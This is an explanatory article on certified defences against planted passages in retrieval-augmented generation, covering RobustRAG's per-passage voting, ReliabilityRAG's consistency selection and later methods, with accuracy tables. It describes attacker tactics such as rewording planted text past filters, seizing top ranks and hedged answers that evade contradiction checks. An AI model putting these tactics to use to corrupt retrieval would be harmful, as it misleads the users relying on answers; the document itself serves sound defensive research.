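Attackers can keep rewording planted text until a filter fails to recognise it. Another kind of defence is designed for cases where some planted text gets through, and limits how far a few passages can change the answer, whatever they contain. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presents RobustRAG as the first such defence with a mathematical guarantee.

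### One answer per passage

RobustRAG has the model answer the question from each retrieved passage separately, then combines the answers. A planted passage can spoil the answer drawn from it, but it can't discredit the other passages the way CorruptRAG's text does when all the passages share one prompt.

The simplest way to combine answers is a majority vote, which RobustRAG uses for multiple-choice questions. Suppose the library system retrieves ten passages about Saturday hours. Seven give the right time, one gives a wrong time, and two give no time. An attacker plants passages that repeat the wrong time. In the worst case, each planted passage displaces one with the right time, which cuts the right answer's lead by two votes.

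| Planted passages | Votes for the right time | Votes for the wrong time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 1 |
| 1 | 6 | 2 |
| 2 | 5 | 3 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 |

The right answer still wins with two planted passages, but three produce a tie. Planted passages push out the lowest-ranked clean ones, so the outcome also depends on the order of the clean passages. If the two clean passages that give no time ranked last, the attacker would need four planted passages for a tie.

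To check a question against $k'$ planted passages, Xiang and colleagues remove the $k'$ lowest-ranked clean passages and count the votes of the rest. If the lead is greater than $k'$, nothing written in the planted passages can change the result. In the worst case above, removing two passages leaves 5 votes to 1, and the lead of four guarantees the result. Removing three leaves 4 to 1, and the lead of three is too small to guarantee it.

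### Combining free-form answers

A simple vote doesn't work for free-form answers, because "10 a.m." and "The library opens at ten" would count as different answers. RobustRAG has two variants for such answers.

The keyword variant discards every "I don't know" and extracts the keywords from each remaining answer, counting a word only once per answer. It keeps the words that reach a minimum count, then asks the model to answer the question from those words alone, without the passages. For short answers, the minimum is 3 or a fifth of the number of remaining answers, whichever is lower. With ten remaining answers, the minimum is 2, so the variant drops any word that appears only in the answer from one planted passage.

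To certify a result, a separate procedure sorts the words in the clean answers by how common they are. The system always keeps words that are common enough and never keeps those that are too rare, but an attacker can determine whether it keeps the words in between. The procedure therefore generates an answer for every combination of these words and records the worst answer. If there are more than about 15 of them, it certifies nothing.

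The published procedure seems to miss a case. If only four clean passages and one planted passage produce answers, the minimum count falls to 1, and the system keeps any word from the planted passage. But the procedure tries only words found in the clean answers. If the experiments followed it literally, some certified results for the keyword variant may be too high.

The decoding variant builds the answer one token at a time. For each passage, the model estimates the probability of every possible next token, and the system adds up each token's estimates across passages. One passage can add at most 1 to a token's total, so $k'$ planted passages can shrink the gap between the top two tokens by at most $k'$. To certify a short answer, the clean passages must give the leading token an advantage of more than $k'$ at every step, much as in the vote. In longer answers, when the gap is too small,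 the system uses the token the model would choose without any passages.

### Certified and clean accuracy

Certified accuracy is the share of questions for which the procedure proves that the answer stays correct. The proof holds even if the attacker knows the whole system, writes anything in the planted passages and places them at any rank. Xiang and colleagues tested 100 questions from each data set with ten Google results and one planted passage. RealtimeQA contains questions about current events.

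| Model and variant | RealtimeQA, clean | RealtimeQA, certified | Natural Questions, clean | Natural Questions, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, keyword | 71% | 38% | 61% | 26% |
| Mistral 7B, decoding | 62% | 37% | 62% | 29% |
| Llama 2 7B, keyword | 64% | 34% | 56% | 31% |
| Llama 2 7B, decoding | 61% | 31% | 53% | 36% |
| GPT-3.5, keyword | 56.4% | 37.8% | 54.2% | 37.0% |

On a multiple-choice version of RealtimeQA, where the system could simply count votes, certified accuracy was 69–71% and clean accuracy 76–81%.

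Certified accuracy is a lower bound. When the researchers ran two attacks on RealtimeQA, Mistral with the keyword variant still answered 72% of questions correctly, compared with the certified 38%. The gap consists of questions that the proof did not cover but the model still answered correctly under these attacks. A better attack might succeed on some of them.

The guarantee is weaker if the attacker can edit pages that already rank well instead of only adding new ones. With Mistral, certified accuracy then falls from 38% to 28% for the keyword variant on RealtimeQA, and from 29% to 13% for the decoding variant on Natural Questions.

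An operator can't run the certification on a live question, because it requires the right answer and the clean passages. But the lead in a live vote can still rule out some attacks. Each planted passage changes the lead by at most two, so if the lead is more than four, two planted passages can't have changed the winner.

### How ranking limits the guarantee

The guarantee depends on how many retrieved passages are planted, regardless of how many authors wrote them. In the library example, three chunks of one long document could produce a tie if the weakest of them outscored the eighth-best clean chunk. If planted passages fill most of the places, as they did in PoisonedRAG (96%), a vote would favour the false answer. Per-source limits might keep planted passages in the minority, but only if the operator can tell which passages share an author.

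Xiang and colleagues' results show the same limit. Certified accuracy on the multiple-choice questions was still above 50% with three planted passages out of ten, but it was zero on the short-answer version of RealtimeQA with five out of ten.

#### When more passages help

Raising k can increase exposure to planted texts, but under voting each one gets only one vote. Suppose the right time leads by 5 to 3 among ten passages, two of them planted, and the attacker has planted no others. If four of the next ten passages give the right time and six give none, the lead grows to 9 to 3.

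In Xiang and colleagues' tests with one planted passage, both certified and clean accuracy rose as the number of retrieved passages, k, increased from 2 to 20. The gains were smaller above k = 10 because lower-ranked passages added less relevant information.

Retrieving more passages doesn't help if the attacker has several texts ranked just below the cutoff. If six of the next ten passages are planted and four give the right time, the vote is tied at 9 to 9.

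Extra clean passages also don't help if they lack the answer. Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025), in *ReliabilityRAG*, found that on average only 26% of the search results for a RealtimeQA question contained the answer verbatim, compared with 31% for Natural Questions and 19% for TriviaQA. At 31%, ten results give about three correct votes, so three planted passages could force a tie without displacing any of the correct ones. The results were search snippets, which are often cut off, so full pages would probably contain the answer more often.

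### A consistent majority that favours high ranks

Shen and colleagues propose a defence called ReliabilityRAG that selects passages instead of combining answers. As in RobustRAG, the model first answers from each passage alone, and the system drops passages that produce "I don't know". A second model then checks every pair of answers for contradictions. The system finds the largest set of passages whose answers don't contradict each other, and the first model writes the final answer from that whole set. If two sets are equally large, the system chooses the one with higher-ranked passages.

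If the contradiction checks were perfect, this method would select exactly the clean passages whenever they outnumbered the planted ones. Shen and colleagues prove a weaker result for imperfect checks. If at most a fifth of the passages are planted and the error rates are low enough, the chance of selecting any planted passage shrinks exponentially as the number of passages grows.

With eight clean passages, the rate of false contradictions between them must be below 6.25%, and with 16 it must be below 3.1%. In simulations with a 5% rate, the defence rarely selected planted passages until they made up more than about three of 10 passages or seven of 20.

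The proof also assumes that errors in different pairs are independent, but an attacker can violate this assumption. If the right answer is 10 a.m., a planted passage can lead the model to answer "10 a.m. or noon". The checker rarely treats this as a contradiction of "10 a.m.", so the same wording can get the passage past every comparison. Shen and colleagues tried this attack with the planted passage ranked first. The defence selected the passage for 72.4% of questions, compared with 61.4% for a plain attack, but accuracy didn't fall because the model usually chose the right one of the two answers.

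#### Whether a high rank means a reliable passage

Searching for the largest consistent set takes too long when there are many passages. For 50 passages, ReliabilityRAG draws 20 samples of two passages each, generates an answer from each sample and looks for a consistent majority among those answers. It draws high-ranked passages more often, with about a 10% chance in each draw for the first passage and about 0.06% for the fiftieth.

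The table shows accuracy on Natural Questions with one planted instruction at different ranks.

| Model | Method | No attack | Ranked 1st | Ranked 25th | Ranked 50th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | Ordinary RAG | 55.0% | 39.4% | 15.2% | 13.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | RobustRAG | 53.6% | 52.8% | 53.4% | 54.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | ReliabilityRAG | 58.0% | 50.4% | 55.4% | 56.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Ordinary RAG | 65.4% | 30.2% | 55.2% | 49.4% |
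| GPT-4o-mini | RobustRAG | 63.4% | 60.6% | 63.4% | 63.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | ReliabilityRAG | 68.6% | 60.8% | 67.4% | 68.6% |

ReliabilityRAG was more accurate than RobustRAG when the planted text ranked 25th or 50th, but this advantage nearly disappeared or reversed when the text ranked first. On TriviaQA, with a planted false claim ranked first, ReliabilityRAG's accuracy was 59.6% with GPT-4o-mini and 53.2% with Llama, below RobustRAG's 62.6% and 57.6%. With Mistral on RealtimeQA, the attack succeeded about 22% of the time when the planted text ranked first and 1% when it ranked 50th.

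The loss at first place is larger than the theory suggests. Shen and colleagues calculate that sampling gives a robust answer at least 97.86% of the time when planted text has a tenth of the total weight. A single passage in first place has almost exactly that weight, yet the defence selected it for 61.4% of questions. On average, it would appear in only about four of the 20 samples, but many clean samples contain no answer and drop out, so those four can make up a much larger share of those that remain.

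Shen and colleagues justify trusting high ranks by pointing to more than two decades of work against manipulation in web search. That work may make it hard to reach first place on Google. But in their experiments they reordered the Google results with a relevance reranker, so a snippet's rank depended on how well it matched the question. They also put the planted text at each rank themselves, so the tests don't show how hard it is to get planted text to a high rank.

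In embedding-based search, an attacker who knows the question can often get a planted passage ranked first, as Ben-Tov and Sharif did consistently. Giving extra weight to high-ranked passages would then favour the attacker. Xiang and colleagues treat rank as open to manipulation and don't rely on it. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that search rank may not suit company files or social media, and suggest other signals, such as an author's seniority or a paper's citations.

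The tests with several planted passages also favoured the defence, by putting all the planted passages at the lowest ranks and replacing clean passages that lacked the answer with rewordings of ones that had it. With four of ten passages planted, ReliabilityRAG answered about 52% of RealtimeQA questions correctly and RobustRAG about 26%. An attacker who took the top four places could do much more damage.

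### Costs

Both methods need an extra model call for each passage or sample. RobustRAG took only 1.16 to 3.65 times as long as ordinary RAG because these calls are short and can run in parallel. With Mistral, ReliabilityRAG raised the median time per question from 0.17 to 0.61 seconds for ten passages, and from 0.25 to 1.32 seconds for 50.

RobustRAG can also lower accuracy when there is no attack. Xiang and colleagues describe the loss on short questions as minimal in most cases, but GPT-3.5 lost nine percentage points on RealtimeQA. In Shen and colleagues' tests with ten passages, Mistral's accuracy on Natural Questions was 56.2% with ordinary RAG, 46.4% with RobustRAG and 60% with ReliabilityRAG.

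The loss is larger for long answers, where keywords leave out much of the content. On a biography-writing task, Mistral scored 78.4 out of 100 with ordinary RAG, 64.8 with the keyword variant and 71.2 with the better decoding variant. The certified score for that decoding variant, 45.6, is an estimate because the researchers checked only a sample of the possible responses.

Neither method suits questions that require facts from several passages. Suppose a visitor asks which of two library branches opens earlier on Saturday, and each branch's hours are on a separate page. Neither page alone contains the answer, so the model may output "I don't know" for each. ReliabilityRAG would then drop both pages before the final prompt.

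RobustRAG can put several passages in each group, which lets the model combine facts within a group. With groups of three, Mistral using the decoding variant recovered the seven points it had lost on RealtimeQA. But ten passages then make only four groups, and two planted passages can affect half of them. Xiang and colleagues tested only questions that one passage can answer, and suggest splitting harder questions into simpler ones.

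ReliabilityRAG handles long answers better because the model reads the selected passages together in the last step. On the biographies, Mistral scored 73.5 with ReliabilityRAG and 72.9 with ordinary RAG. But reading the passages together also lets them influence each other again. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that a planted text could be harmless when the model reads it alone but cause a false answer when the model reads it with other passages, and their proof doesn't cover this attack.

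### Later guarantees

Newer defences are designed to avoid generating a separate answer for each passage, but their proofs guarantee something different. In *PRA-RAG*, Tan, Zheng and colleagues (2026) retrieve more passages than the system needs, form every possible subset of a fixed size and represent each subset by its embeddings. They then choose a subset near the centre of the majority. They report 71% accuracy and 1% attack success on MS MARCO with a fifth of the retrieved passages planted.

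The guarantee requires more than half of the subsets to be free of planted text. Ten passages form 45 subsets of two. Two planted passages leave 28 subsets clean, which is enough, but three leave only 21. With subsets of three, even two planted passages are too many.

Tan and colleagues certify a limit on how far planted text can move the combined embedding. That limit doesn't guarantee a correct answer, because a true passage and a false one can have very similar embeddings, as the library's page and the visitor's comment do. Their assumptions are also inconsistent. They first say that clean and planted passages don't have to be clearly separated, but then rely on such a separation to link the result to the clean passages.

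In *RAGSentinel*, Quan, Gao and colleagues (2026) measure how each passage changes the internal state of a separate, smaller model and remove the outliers. For k passages, this takes k + 1 runs of the smaller model but only one call to the model that writes the answer. They prove that the selected passages contain no planted text if planted passages are in the minority, clean passages cluster together, and planted passages lie far enough from the clean ones. The last condition assumes much of what a defender would want to establish, and they don't claim that every false passage meets it. Even attackers who knew the method in their tests had no access to the smaller model.

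Xiang and colleagues recommend extending defences to the retrieval stage, so that fewer planted passages reach the vote. *RAGPart & RAGMask* (2025) works at that stage and gives a sufficient condition for its robustness.

The RobustRAG and ReliabilityRAG results come from models released in 2024 or earlier. The arithmetic of the vote applies to any model, but the certified percentages vary by model. If a newer model found the right answer in more passages, that answer would have a larger lead in the vote, so an operator would have to repeat the certification after changing models.
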